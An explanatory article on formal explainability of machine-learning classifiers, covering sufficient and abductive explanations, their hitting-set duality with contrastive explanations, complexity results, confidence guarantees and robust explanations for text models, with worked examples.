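# Model explanations with provable guarantees: minimality, robustness and statistical certificates

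## What does it mean for an explanation to carry a guarantee?

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input. It might label a loan application "approve" or "reject", or label an image with the digit it shows. The input consists of features, such as an income, a word or the brightness of a pixel. In machine learning, a training procedure sets the classifier's internal numbers from examples, and people who rely on the classifier usually cannot tell from those numbers why a particular input got its label. Explainable AI tries to supply reasons after the fact. Formal explainability, a branch of that field, produces explanations that come with a mathematical proof.

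These explanations name a few features of the input and state that those features are enough to determine the label. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary journal that lets software reject papers. An author who asks why a paper was rejected might be told that it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that the software rejects every such paper. A single accepted paper with those two properties would refute this explanation. The explanation does not imply that a shorter paper would be accepted.

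### Why scores and rules of thumb were not enough

The most popular tools, LIME and SHAP, score every feature, but the scores come with no such guarantee. LIME fits a simple weighted model to the classifier's outputs near the input and uses the weights as scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Each feature's score is the average change in the model's expected output when that feature's value becomes known.

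*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives small models in which a feature that matters gets a SHAP score of zero, which most people would take to mean that it did not matter. One of these models has two binary features. When feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 regardless of feature 2. When feature 1 is 0, the output is −1/2 if feature 2 is 0 and 3/2 if feature 2 is 1. For the input (1, 1), feature 1 therefore determines the output by itself, yet its SHAP score is 0. The average output over the four possible inputs is 3/4, and learning feature 1 raises the expected output by 1/4, to 1. If feature 2 is already known, the expected output is 5/4, and learning feature 1 lowers it by 1/4, to 1. These two changes cancel in the score. Feature 2 scores 1/4, although it has no influence on the output while feature 1 stays at 1.

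The scores here are calculated correctly. Shapley values divide the gap between this output and the average output among the features. A feature can determine the output but raise the average in one case and lower it in another, and these effects can cancel in its score. Létoffé and colleagues call such scores misleading, which seems fair if the user wants to know what determined the prediction, but less so if they want the gap divided.

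A model with two features also provides little evidence of how often this happens. The same researchers compared SHAP's rankings with those of a variant score they based on sufficiency, using ten tabular datasets and the MNIST images of handwritten digits. On a scale where 1 means the two methods rank the top features identically, average agreement ranged from 0.84 on the small iris dataset to 0 on MNIST.

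Other tools return a set of features instead of scores. Anchors, for example, produces an if-then rule. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) tested such sets in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*. They trained boosted trees (many small decision trees whose scores add up) on five datasets and used a logic solver to search the entire input space for an input that matched the named features but got a different label. On four of the datasets, the solver found such an input for 80.5% to 99.7% of the Anchors rules and 61.3% to 94.1% of the LIME sets. On the fifth, a set of consumer loans, the figures were 3.0% and 24.0%.

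One of their examples can be checked without a solver. An animal classifier labelled a pit viper "reptile", and Anchors explained the label with four properties: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad in the same dataset has all four, but the model labels it "amphibian".

These failure rates need some discounting. LIME comes with no guarantee that its top features suffice. Ignatiev and colleagues turned its weights into sets, using as many features as a proven explanation had needed. Both tools work from the neighbourhood of one input, whereas the solver could pick any combination of values, including combinations that never occur. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) excluded inputs that contradict regularities in the data, which removed some of the counterexamples. The share of correct sets was then mostly above 80% for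 SHAP, 60% for Anchors and 40% for LIME. These rates are much better, but without a proof, a user still cannot tell whether a particular set is correct.

### Sufficient explanations

Write f for the classifier, x for the input and S for a set of features. A completion of S is a full input z that agrees with x on every feature in S. The features outside S are free: a completion may set them in any way. S is a sufficient explanation if

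f(z) = f(x) for every completion z of S.

The literature also uses the names "sufficient reason" and "abductive explanation", often with a requirement of minimality built in.

If S contains all the features, the only completion is x itself, so S is always sufficient. But this explanation is uninformative, because an explanation is informative to the extent that it leaves features out. More generally, adding features to a sufficient set only removes completions, so the larger set is sufficient too. A sufficient explanation can therefore contain any number of unnecessary features. In practice, Yu and colleagues found that the vast majority of the correct sets from LIME, SHAP and Anchors contained unnecessary features.

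Researchers therefore look for small sets, and they use two standards. A sufficient explanation is subset-minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee. It is cardinality-minimal if no other sufficient explanation has fewer features. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) show the difference in *Unifying Formal Explanations* with a classifier that returns 1 when x₁ = 1, or when x₂ and x₃ both equal 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), the sets {1} and {2, 3} are both sufficient. The set {2, 3} is subset-minimal because it needs both its features, but it is not cardinality-minimal because {1} is smaller. Cardinality-minimality is the stronger property. An input can also have more than one subset-minimal explanation, so a user who receives {2, 3} would be wrong to conclude that feature 1 plays no part.

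A contrastive explanation is a set of features that can alter the label if they change while all the others stay fixed. A set is contrastive exactly when the remaining features are not sufficient. In the same example, changing feature 1 alone does not alter the label, because features 2 and 3 still determine it, but changing features 1 and 2 together does.

### An example to carry forward

Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, use a small classifier with five binary features, weights (5, 1, −3, 2, −1) and a threshold of 5. The classifier adds up the weights of the features that equal 1 and returns label 1 if the total is at least 5, and label 0 otherwise. The input to explain, (1, 0, 0, 1, 1), scores 5 + 2 − 1 = 6, one point above the threshold, so it gets label 1.

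A feature with a negative weight supports label 1 when its value is 0, so some of the zeros may matter as much as the ones. How few of the five values could one report and still guarantee label 1? How many fewer would be needed if the guarantee were allowed to fail occasionally?

### Certain, probable, and probably probable

A guarantee about a set S can take three forms. In the strictest, the label holds for every completion in a stated region, which may be the whole input space or only the inputs close to x, such as those in which each feature changes by at most ε. One counterexample inside the region refutes the guarantee, which does not cover inputs outside it.

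A weaker form says that the label holds for at least a share δ of the completions, when a stated distribution D generates them:

Pr[f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S] ≥ δ, with z drawn from D.

The probability on the left is the precision of S, and a set that meets the condition is a δ-sufficient reason. In the three-feature example, the set {2} has four completions, and the label changes only when features 1 and 3 both equal 0. The precision is 0.75 if all four completions are equally likely, but 0.99 if features 1 and 3 are independent and each equals 1 with probability 0.9. Only the distribution differs between these cases, so a value of δ means little unless the reader knows the distribution.

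Both of these are claims about the model, and someone with enough computing power could check them exactly. Often nobody has that much, and a program estimates the precision from random completions instead. The resulting statement is a statistical certificate: the samples support a precision of at least δ, with confidence 1−γ. Subercaseaux and colleagues give the standard bound, which follows from Hoeffding's inequality. To land within t of the true precision with probability at least 1−γ, it is enough to draw

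M = ln(2/γ) / (2t²)

samples. For a margin of t = 0.05 and a confidence of 99%, that comes to 1,060 samples, however many features the model has. A confidence of 99.9% takes 1,521. Narrowing the margin costs far more: t = 0.01 at 99% confidence takes about 26,500.

The two percentages in such a certificate measure different things. Suppose a program reports a precision of at least 0.70 with 99% confidence. The precision bound means that up to 30% of completions may get another label even if the certificate is correct. The confidence level means that in at most about one run in a hundred, the samples will be so unrepresentative that the reported bound is false. Drawing more samples makes the estimate more reliable but doesn't change the true precision. Sampling also can't prove that every completion keeps the label, because if one completion in a billion flips it, a thousand draws will almost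 certainly miss that completion.

### What it costs to be sure

For the five-feature model, one can list all the completions by hand. But a hundred free binary features allow about 10³⁰ completions, and a free real-valued feature allows infinitely many. For such cases one uses a verifier, a program that takes a model, a region of inputs and a property, and either proves that the property holds throughout the region or returns an input that violates it. To test a candidate explanation, one fixes the features in S, lets the others range over the region and uses the verifier to check whether the label stays the same.

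*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off among neural network verifiers. Some encode the network exactly, as a system of constraints, but handle only small and medium-sized networks. Others compute upper and lower bounds layer by layer, which is fast but can be inconclusive. The strongest current tools combine such bounds with repeatedly splitting the region being checked into smaller pieces. These tools have improved quickly but still do not scale to state-of-the-art networks.

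Part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem, and the literature expresses it through complexity classes. Three of them come up repeatedly.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as a large family of search problems, such as finding values that make a logical formula true. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem in reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. In practice, solvers handle many instances quickly but take exponentially long on others. Verifying a neural network is NP-hard, so even testing a single candidate set can take that long.

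Finding a smallest sufficient explanation for a neural network is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. It requires searching the 2ⁿ subsets of n features for a smallest one that keeps the label the same whatever values the remaining features take. Checking a single subset is already a hard verification problem, and even if each check were instant, the search would need exponentially many of them in the worst case.

*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) proves that when the guarantee is probabilistic, deciding whether a δ-sufficient reason of a given size exists is NP^PP-hard for 1/2 ≤ δ < 1. The NP part comes from searching over sets, and the PP part comes from checking whether enough completions of each set keep the label. When the guarantee is not probabilistic, a single counterexample is enough to reject a set. Wäldchen and colleagues point out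 that sampling removes most of the difficulty of the check, because it fails only when the true precision is very close to δ. Sampling does not remove the need to search over sets.

All these results describe the worst case for a type of model, and they differ greatly between types. Barceló and colleagues worked out the following for models with binary features. "Polynomial" means a reasonably fast method exists for every case. "Complete" means the problem is among the hardest in its class. coNP is the mirror image of NP, in which a counterexample settles the answer "no", and #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions.

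| Task | Decision trees and similar diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether one set is sufficient | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find the size of a smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the completions with label 1 | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The column for linear models implies that if the five-feature example had many more features, a smallest set that guarantees the label with certainty would still be easy to find, but the exact precision of a set that leaves the label uncertain would be very hard to compute. For decision trees, the precision is easy to compute and a smallest guaranteeing set is very hard to find.

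Every problem in the table is computationally hard for neural networks. Most work on provable explanations therefore settles for a weaker standard, subset-minimality, according to Refaeli and colleagues. Ignatiev and colleagues note that finding a subset-minimal explanation takes only about one check per feature, with no search over all possible feature sets.

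## How does abductive reasoning find a minimal explanation?

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2019), by Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, describes a procedure that finds a subset-minimal explanation with one check per feature. Abduction means reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Here the observation is the label, the background knowledge is the model, and the possible hypotheses are the input's feature values. The task is to pick a few of those values that, together with the model, guarantee the label.

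Logicians had studied this task long before it arose in machine learning. An implicant of a formula is a set of values that forces the formula to be true, and it is prime if no smaller part of it also does so. A sufficient explanation is therefore an implicant of the statement "the model returns this label", and an abductive explanation is a prime implicant of it.

Shih, Choi and Darwiche had already used prime implicants in 2018 to explain the predictions of Bayesian network classifiers, which compute a label from a set of conditional probabilities. They first compiled the classifier into a decision diagram, a branching chart of yes/no questions, and then extracted "PI-explanations" from it. In 2020 Darwiche and Hirth called the same thing a "sufficient reason", with minimality as part of the definition. The compiled diagram can be exponentially large, and the 2018 method only handled Bayesian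 networks. Ignatiev and colleagues skipped the compilation. They only needed a way to write the model as a list of constraints and a solver that could answer queries about the list.

### Writing a network as constraints

Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, use a neural network small enough to follow by hand. It has three features, each between 0 and 4, and two hidden neurons:

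h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₃)

h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂ − x₃)

The network returns class A if h₁ ≥ 4h₂, and class B otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 3), h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 0, so the label is A.

The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, is the only part of this network that isn't linear. Ignatiev and colleagues dealt with it by using an encoding that Fischetti and Jo had published in 2018. It turns the network into a mixed-integer program, a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For the second neuron, the encoding adds a variable s₂ and a switch z₂:

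−x₁ + x₂ − x₃ = h₂ − s₂, with h₂ ≥ 0, s₂ ≥ 0 and z₂ either 0 or 1

if z₂ = 1 then h₂ ≤ 0; if z₂ = 0 then s₂ ≤ 0

The switch forces either h₂ or s₂ to be zero. If the weighted sum on the left is positive, h₂ equals it; if the sum is negative, h₂ is 0 and s₂ equals the sum's absolute value. For the input (1, 1, 3) the sum is −3, so h₂ = 0, s₂ = 3 and z₂ = 1. A larger network needs one such block per neuron. Many networks end with a step that rescales the outputs into probabilities, but the encoding can omit this step because it never changes which output is largest.

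To check whether x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3 guarantee class A, we give the solver an entailment query made up of the network's constraints, the allowed range of each feature, these two equations, and the condition for a different label, h₁ < 4h₂. If the solver proves that the constraints have no solution, then no completion changes the label and the set is sufficient. Any solution it finds is a counterexample.

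In this case there is no solution. The two fixed values make h₁ equal to 5, and h₂ equal to max(0, x₂ − 4), which is 0 because x₂ is at most 4. The proof depends on that range. If x₂ could go up to 6, h₂ could reach 2, and the label would change because 4 × 2 is more than 5. So a guarantee "over the whole feature space" covers only the specified feature ranges. These can be narrowed to a small region around the input, which makes the guarantee easier to meet.

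### Deleting features one at a time

The deletion algorithm starts with every feature fixed at its value in the input, which is always sufficient. It then goes through the features once, in some order, freeing each one and running the entailment query on the features that are still fixed. If the query finds a counterexample, the algorithm fixes the feature again; otherwise, the feature stays free. The features still fixed at the end are the explanation.

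The linear model with weights (5, 1, −3, 2, −1) and threshold 5 doesn't need a solver, because the worst completion is easy to find. It sets every free feature with a positive weight to 0 and every one with a negative weight to 1. If the total still reaches 5, the set of fixed features is sufficient. The input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) scores 6, and deletion in the order 1 to 5 goes as follows.

| Feature tested | Features still fixed | Lowest possible total | Decision |
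|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | keep feature 1 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 6 | drop feature 2 |
| 3 | 1, 4, 5 | 3 | keep feature 3 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 5 | 4 | keep feature 4 |
| 5 | 1, 3, 4 | 6 | drop feature 5 |

The explanation is {1, 3, 4}. Its four completions score 6, 7, 7 and 8, and all of them get label 1. Feature 3 is in the explanation even though its value is 0, because turning it on would lower the score by three. Feature 5 isn't needed, because its value of 1 already counts against the label and changing it can only raise the score.

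The algorithm kept feature 1 while four other features were fixed, and it later freed two of those four. It is therefore not obvious that feature 1 is still necessary, or that a single pass is enough.

A feature that the algorithm keeps can't become removable later, because removing features from an insufficient set never makes it sufficient. The first test showed that {2, 3, 4, 5} is insufficient. Its subset {3, 4} is therefore insufficient too, so feature 1 has to stay in {1, 3, 4}. The same argument applies to every other feature that the algorithm keeps.

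This argument works for any model, not just linear ones, provided the solver gives exact answers. If the solver runs out of time on a query, the algorithm can keep the feature. The resulting explanation is still sufficient, but it may not be minimal.

### "Why?" and "why not?"

A user may also want to know what would have changed the label. In the running example, changing feature 1 alone lowers the total to 1, changing feature 3 alone lowers it to 3, and changing feature 4 alone lowers it to 4. Each of these changes flips the label, but changing features 2 and 5, separately or together, does not. So {1}, {3} and {4} are the subset-minimal contrastive explanations. The smallest set that shares a feature with each of them is {1, 3, 4}, the same set that deletion found.

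A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with every set in the collection. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the abductive explanations of a prediction are the minimal hitting sets of its subset-minimal contrastive explanations, and vice versa. They adapted Reiter's 1987 result on diagnosing faults.

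A set of features S is sufficient exactly when it hits every contrastive explanation, meaning that it contains at least one feature from each. If S misses a contrastive explanation, all the features in that explanation are free, and changing them can flip the label, so S isn't sufficient. Conversely, if S isn't sufficient, some completion of S has a different label, and the features in which it differs from the input contain a contrastive explanation that S misses. A sufficient set is therefore subset-minimal exactly when dropping any of its features would make it miss a contrastive explanation.

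The running example is a little too easy, since each of its contrastive explanations has only one feature. The earlier classifier that returns 1 when x₁ = 1, or when x₂ and x₃ both equal 1, has larger ones. At the input (1, 1, 1), changing features 1 and 2 flips the label, and so does changing features 1 and 3, so the contrastive explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. The minimal sets that hit both are {1} and {2, 3}, which are the two abductive explanations.

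The duality is useful in practice because contrastive explanations are easier to find. Finding one takes a number of queries logarithmic in the number of features, whereas every algorithm known in 2020 for finding one abductive explanation needed a linear number in the worst case. There was also no known way to list abductive explanations without collecting contrastive ones along the way.

Contrastive explanations can also be informative on their own. In the 2020 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees to tell real MNIST digits from fakes made by an image generator. Both SHAP and the model's own importance scores highlighted pixels near the edge of the image, even though digits sit in the middle. Most of these pixels were contrastive explanations of size one, so changing any one of them was enough to change the prediction, a fragility that the importance scores didn't show. The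 generator often left a few grey pixels near the edge, which real digits rarely have, and the classifier used them to tell the two apart.

### Finding a smallest explanation

Deletion guarantees that no feature in the explanation is superfluous, but a different set of features may give a shorter explanation. The 2019 paper's second algorithm uses hitting sets to find a cardinality-minimal explanation, meaning one with the fewest possible features.

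This algorithm keeps a list of feature sets that any sufficient explanation must hit, meaning that it must contain at least one feature from each. In each round, the algorithm computes a smallest set that hits every set on the list and uses the solver to check whether that set is sufficient. If it is, the algorithm returns it. If not, the solver produces a counterexample, and the algorithm adds to the list the set of features in which the counterexample differs from the input.

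In the running example the list starts empty, so the first candidate is the empty set. Suppose the solver returns the counterexample (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), which differs from the input only in feature 1. The next candidate, {1}, fails on (1, 0, 1, 1, 1), which puts {3} on the list. The candidate {1, 3} fails on (1, 0, 0, 0, 1), which puts {4} on the list. There is no counterexample to {1, 3, 4}, so the algorithm stops after four queries.

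The method always returns a smallest sufficient explanation, because every sufficient explanation must contain at least one feature from each set on the list, and the candidate is a smallest set that does.

This method can take many rounds. In my trace of the example, each counterexample changed a single feature, which is the most useful kind. But the solver could equally well have started with (0, 1, 1, 0, 0), which differs from the input in all five features and so shows only that the explanation can't be empty. Unhelpful counterexamples like this can make the list very long, and in the worst case the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. Each round also requires computing a smallest hitting set, which is itself an NP-hard problem.

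Whether this difficulty can be reduced, and by how much, depends on the type of model. Barceló and colleagues showed that linear models allow a shortcut: ranking the features by how far the total would move against the label if each one changed, then taking features from the top until the set is sufficient. In the running example, the top three are feature 1 (5 points), feature 3 (3 points) and feature 4 (2 points), and together they are sufficient.

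Decision trees don't have such a ranking, because the value of fixing one feature depends on which others are fixed. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding a smallest explanation for a tree is hard by translating a hard graph problem into it. The problem is harder still for neural networks, even those with a small, fixed number of layers.

Deletion, by contrast, is fast for decision trees because each check is fast. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that one can also compute all the contrastive explanations of a tree's prediction in polynomial time, but not all the abductive ones.

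There is a similar gap for neural networks. Barceló and colleagues proved that deciding whether a label can be flipped by changing at most k features is NP-complete, which puts it one level below the problem of finding k features that guarantee the label in the polynomial hierarchy. A single input with the other label is enough to show that a change works, whereas showing that k features guarantee the label requires ruling out every such input that shares those features.

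### What the first experiments found

The networks in the first experiments were tiny, with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons. Ignatiev and colleagues trained them on twelve tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features, then explained every sample on a laptop, with a limit of 30 minutes per dataset.

With an integer-programming solver, deletion finished on all twelve datasets, averaging between 0.06 and 0.85 seconds per explanation and taking at most 2.75 seconds. A more general logic solver was faster on some of the easy datasets but took up to 61 seconds on a single sample and failed to finish one dataset. The explanations contained 60.5% of the features on average, ranging from 28.5% for a dataset of votes in the US Congress to 86.7% for a dataset of glass samples.

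The hitting-set algorithm finished on nine datasets. Four of them give an idea of the trade-off:

| Dataset | Features | Deletion: mean length | Deletion: mean time | Smallest: mean length | Smallest: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer | 9 | 5.15 | 0.20 s | 4.86 | 0.41 s |
| Cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 0.32 s | 7.89 | 5.14 s |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 0.06 s | 9.39 | 2.89 s |
| Voting | 16 | 4.56 | 0.13 s | 3.46 | 0.25 s |

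Across the nine datasets that the hitting-set algorithm could finish, the smallest explanations contained 52.6% of the features on average, compared with about 58% for deletion. The 60.5% average for deletion also includes the three datasets that the hitting-set algorithm couldn't finish. Searching for a smallest explanation removed between 0.1 and 2 more features than deletion did, and took between two and almost fifty times as long. Ignatiev and colleagues doubted that this was worth it, and given these results, I think most users would agree.

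Images were much harder. On MNIST, where each image has 784 pixels, the networks had 15 or 20 hidden neurons and only had to tell two digits apart. An explanation took 53 seconds on average to compute and contained about 64% of the pixels, or roughly 500. The hitting-set algorithm didn't finish a single image within an hour. It is hard to see what a person would learn from a list of 500 pixels, even if it provably contains no superfluous ones.

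Ignatiev and colleagues also compared their results with those of Shih, Choi and Darwiche on one member of Congress, whose 16 votes a classifier had labelled "Republican". The smallest explanations for the Bayesian network classifier had 9 votes, while those for four neural networks had between 3 and 5. Ignatiev and colleagues called this impressive and suggested that neural networks may generalise better. But 9 votes was already the minimum for the Bayesian network, so the difference comes from the classifiers, not the methods used to explain them. A classifier that ignores most of the votes will have short explanations even if it is inaccurate.

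### One prediction, many explanations

The 2019 paper includes a model that takes two integers and returns 2 if both are zero or less, and 1 otherwise. For the input (3, 2) it returns 1, and either value alone is enough to guarantee this. There are therefore two abductive explanations, each with one feature, so even asking for a smallest explanation doesn't determine which one to report.

The order of deletion determines which explanation the algorithm reports. If it tests the first integer first, it finds that the second is enough, drops the first and reports "the second integer is 2". In the opposite order, it reports "the first integer is 3", which is also correct.

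Subset-minimal explanations of the same prediction can also differ greatly in length. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, describe a decision tree whose features fall into two blocks. The tree returns 1 when all the features in at least one block are 1. If every feature is 1, the two blocks are the only subset-minimal explanations. With 2 features in the first block and 50 in the second, deletion that starts with the first block returns the 50-feature explanation, even though 2 features would have been enough.

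Ignatiev and colleagues first tested the pixels of the MNIST images from the top left corner to the bottom right. The algorithm dropped the top part of the image and kept the bottom part. They conceded that this gives a user no reasonable hint about why the network chose that digit. Testing the pixels far from the centre first, or the dark pixels first, gave different explanations for the same images, all with the same guarantee.

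In the 2020 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues listed every abductive explanation for every instance in six datasets, using boosted trees with 50 small trees per class. The average number of explanations per instance was 1.8 for a set of loans, 9.4 for a census dataset used to predict income, and 59.2 for a German credit dataset. Listing them all took an average of 0.1 to 2.9 seconds per instance in five of the datasets and 16.9 seconds in the German one, so for models of this size, computing time is seldom a good reason to show only one explanation.

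The order in which the algorithm tests features could matter a great deal if the person running it has a stake in the answer. For example, a bank that would rather not mention an applicant's age can test age first, and the algorithm will drop it whenever the remaining features are enough. The resulting explanation is still provably sufficient and subset-minimal.

Arenas and colleagues define two properties of a feature that don't depend on the order. A feature is necessary if it belongs to every abductive explanation, and relevant if it belongs to at least one. By the duality, the necessary features are exactly those that can flip the label on their own, so finding them takes only one query per feature. In the running example, features 1, 3 and 4 are necessary and features 2 and 5 are irrelevant, so {1, 3, 4} is the only abductive explanation. In the two-integer model, both features are relevant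 and neither is necessary.

### The label is guaranteed, but not the confidence

Most classifiers also output a confidence for the label, which an abductive explanation does not guarantee. In *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) measured how far that confidence can fall. They used boosted trees, in which the sign of the total score determines the label and a standard formula converts the score into a confidence between 0 and 1. For each explanation, they computed the lowest confidence possible when the features outside the explanation take any values.

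The model gave one person in the census dataset a positive label with a confidence of 0.98. An abductive explanation with five features guaranteed that label, but it guaranteed a confidence of only 0.51.

This is to be expected, because deletion keeps freeing features as long as the worst completion stays on the right side of the boundary, however close it gets. To prevent this, Chagas and colleagues' algorithm frees a feature only if the worst completion's score stays beyond a chosen threshold. The proof that one pass is enough still holds, because fixing more features can't make the worst score worse. But each query is now an optimisation problem instead of a yes/no question.

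They explained 100 instances of each class in four datasets. The table shows the averages for the positive class. In the last two columns, every completion had to keep at least 75% of the input's score.

| Dataset | Confidence in the input | Guaranteed by an ordinary explanation | Features | Guaranteed with the 75% threshold | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.84 | 0.59 | 3.5 | 0.81 | 5.3 |
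| Adult (census) | 0.87 | 0.58 | 4.9 | 0.84 | 6.7 |
| Mushroom | 0.99 | 0.62 | 3.3 | 0.99 | 8.0 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.52 | 13.3 | 0.89 | 19.1 |

For the negative class, ordinary explanations guaranteed an average confidence of 0.52 to 0.83 in the label, again well below the model's confidence on the inputs themselves.

Chagas and colleagues call the increase in length modest, but they measure it against the total number of features in the dataset. The new explanations are between 38% and 143% longer than the ordinary ones. Readers may disagree about whether that is modest. Going from five features to seven probably doesn't matter much, but going from thirteen to nineteen might.

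Chagas and colleagues found another explanation of the same length with a better guarantee in between 1% and 34% of cases, depending on the dataset and the class. The three-feature network shows how this can happen. Kolárik and colleagues give {1, 3} as an abductive explanation for the input (1, 1, 3), but {1, 2} and {2, 3} are abductive explanations too. The network's margin in favour of class A is h₁ − 4h₂, which is 5 for this input. The margin never falls below 5 with features 1 and 3 fixed, but it can fall to 3 with features 2 and 3 fixed, and to 2 with features 1 and 2 fixed. Deletion in the order 1, 2, 3 returns {2, 3}, which has the second-best guarantee of the three.

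These confidence figures are the model's own scores, which can be high even when its prediction is wrong. They also describe the worst completion in the whole feature space, which may combine values that no real person or email would have.

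## Are abductive explanations robust, and what do optimal robust explanations add?

A feature often stays in an abductive explanation because of a counterexample that is far from the input and may never occur in practice. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021), La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues considered only inputs close to the one being explained, and called the resulting explanations optimal robust explanations. They worked on neural networks that classify text as positive or negative.

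La Malfa and colleagues write that ordinary abductive explanations ensure robustness of the prediction, although the name "optimal robust explanations" could suggest that ordinary ones are only minimal. They object that this robustness has to hold against changes of any size, which some applications don't need.

### Three meanings of "robust"

*A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) found no agreement on what robustness means for an explanation. Three meanings matter here, and how robust abductive explanations are depends on which one is used.

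In one sense, an explanation is robust if the label stays the same however the free features change. Abductive explanations guarantee this by definition over the whole feature space, while optimal robust explanations guarantee it only within a bounded region around the input, so the abductive guarantee is stronger in this sense.

Robustness can also mean that the explanation stays similar when the input changes slightly. Researchers have mostly studied this for methods that score features. *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes tests that compared explanations of neighbouring inputs. In these tests, methods that perturb the input, a family that includes LIME, were highly unstable.

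Abductive explanations over the whole feature space have some of this stability. Suppose S is an abductive explanation for x, and the input changes only in features outside S. The completions of S are the same as before, so S is still sufficient. The counterexamples that made each feature of S necessary also still exist, so S is still subset-minimal. This guarantee does not cover changes to features inside S.

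A program may return a different explanation when the input changes, even if the old explanation remains valid. Take a classifier that returns 1 when at least one of two binary features is 1. For the input (1, 0), the only abductive explanation is {1}. It is still an abductive explanation for (1, 1), but a deletion algorithm that tries to remove feature 1 first will return {2}.

The last meaning of robustness is that the explanation survives retraining. Many models can fit the same data about equally well, and researchers call these models together a Rashomon set. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of this set. A proof doesn't change that, because the solver analyzes only one model's weights.

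In the linear model with weights (5, 1, −3, 2, −1) and threshold 5, changing one weight can invalidate an explanation without changing the prediction. Suppose retraining changed the second weight from 1 to −2. The input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) would still score 6 and get label 1, because its second feature is 0. But {1, 3, 4} would no longer be sufficient, since turning feature 2 on would lower the score to 4.

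More training data may help in practice. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Poiret and colleagues in which explanations within a Rashomon set became more stable as the dataset grew. The methods in this section certify only the label, so they guarantee nothing about retraining or about whether nearby inputs will get similar explanations.

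### A region around each word

A text classifier first converts each word into a vector of numbers called an embedding. La Malfa and colleagues used embeddings of five numbers, which they trained on the sentiment task itself so that words with a similar effect on the label would lie close together. Each feature is a whole word, so fixing or freeing a word fixes or frees all five of its numbers.

Optimal robust explanations can use two kinds of perturbation region for a free word. The first, an ε-ball, contains every vector within distance ε of the word's own vector. It comes from computer vision, where a small ε means a barely visible change in brightness, but it is much less clear what a distance of 0.05 means for words.

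The other region, which La Malfa and colleagues call a k-nearest-neighbour box, is built from actual words. It is the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the k word vectors closest to the original word's vector. If a set of words is sufficient for boxes with k = 15, replacing each free word with any of its 15 nearest neighbours, in any combination, does not change the label.

The box also contains vectors that match no word. For example, the box around two neighbours with vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1) is the whole unit square, including (1, 0). *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) describes this region as discrete, but by definition it is a solid box. La Malfa and colleagues chose a box because a verifier can handle it more efficiently than a tighter shape around the same words.

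This makes the guarantee stricter than word replacement requires. A proof over the box covers every replacement by the k neighbours and many other vectors, so a counterexample need not be a real sentence. A word can therefore be included in the explanation because of a vector that no text could produce, and the explanation may be longer than a reader needs.

Neither kind of region covers a text with words added, removed or reordered, because the network takes a fixed number of words and each free word changes only in its own position.

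### What "optimal" means

A set of words E is a robust explanation if the label stays the same when the words in E keep their vectors and every other word w takes any vector in B(w), the region around w. This is a sufficient explanation that has to hold for fewer completions. The whole text always qualifies, so we need a further criterion to choose among the candidates.

La Malfa and colleagues give each word a positive cost C(w). An optimal robust explanation is a robust explanation with the lowest total cost:

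minimise Σ C(w) over the words w in E, subject to E being robust.

If every word has the same cost, this is a cardinality-minimal explanation for the region. A user can set other costs to steer the choice, for instance away from words like "the" and "of".

They also prove that every optimal robust explanation is a prime implicant of a modified formula. Let N be the constraints that describe the network, B the constraints that keep each word in its region, and ŷ the statement that the network returns the original label. An abductive explanation over the whole space is a prime implicant of N → ŷ. The modified formula is

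(B ∧ N) → ŷ,

or in words: if the input lies in the region and the network processes it, the label is the original one.

E is an implicant because the formula holds for every input that agrees with the text on E. If the input lies outside the region, the "if" part of the formula is false, so the formula holds. If it lies inside, the label is the original one because E is robust. E is also prime, because no smaller part of it is an implicant. A smaller implicant would also be robust, and it would have a lower cost than E because every word has a positive cost. This would contradict E having the lowest cost.

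The last step requires costs to be positive and additive. If "the" had zero cost, it could stay in an optimal explanation that would be robust without it.

An optimal robust explanation is an abductive explanation for a model whose inputs are restricted to the region. Abductive methods could already look for a smallest set of features, so the main addition is the region, which La Malfa and colleagues call the key difference.

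### Why the whole text comes back

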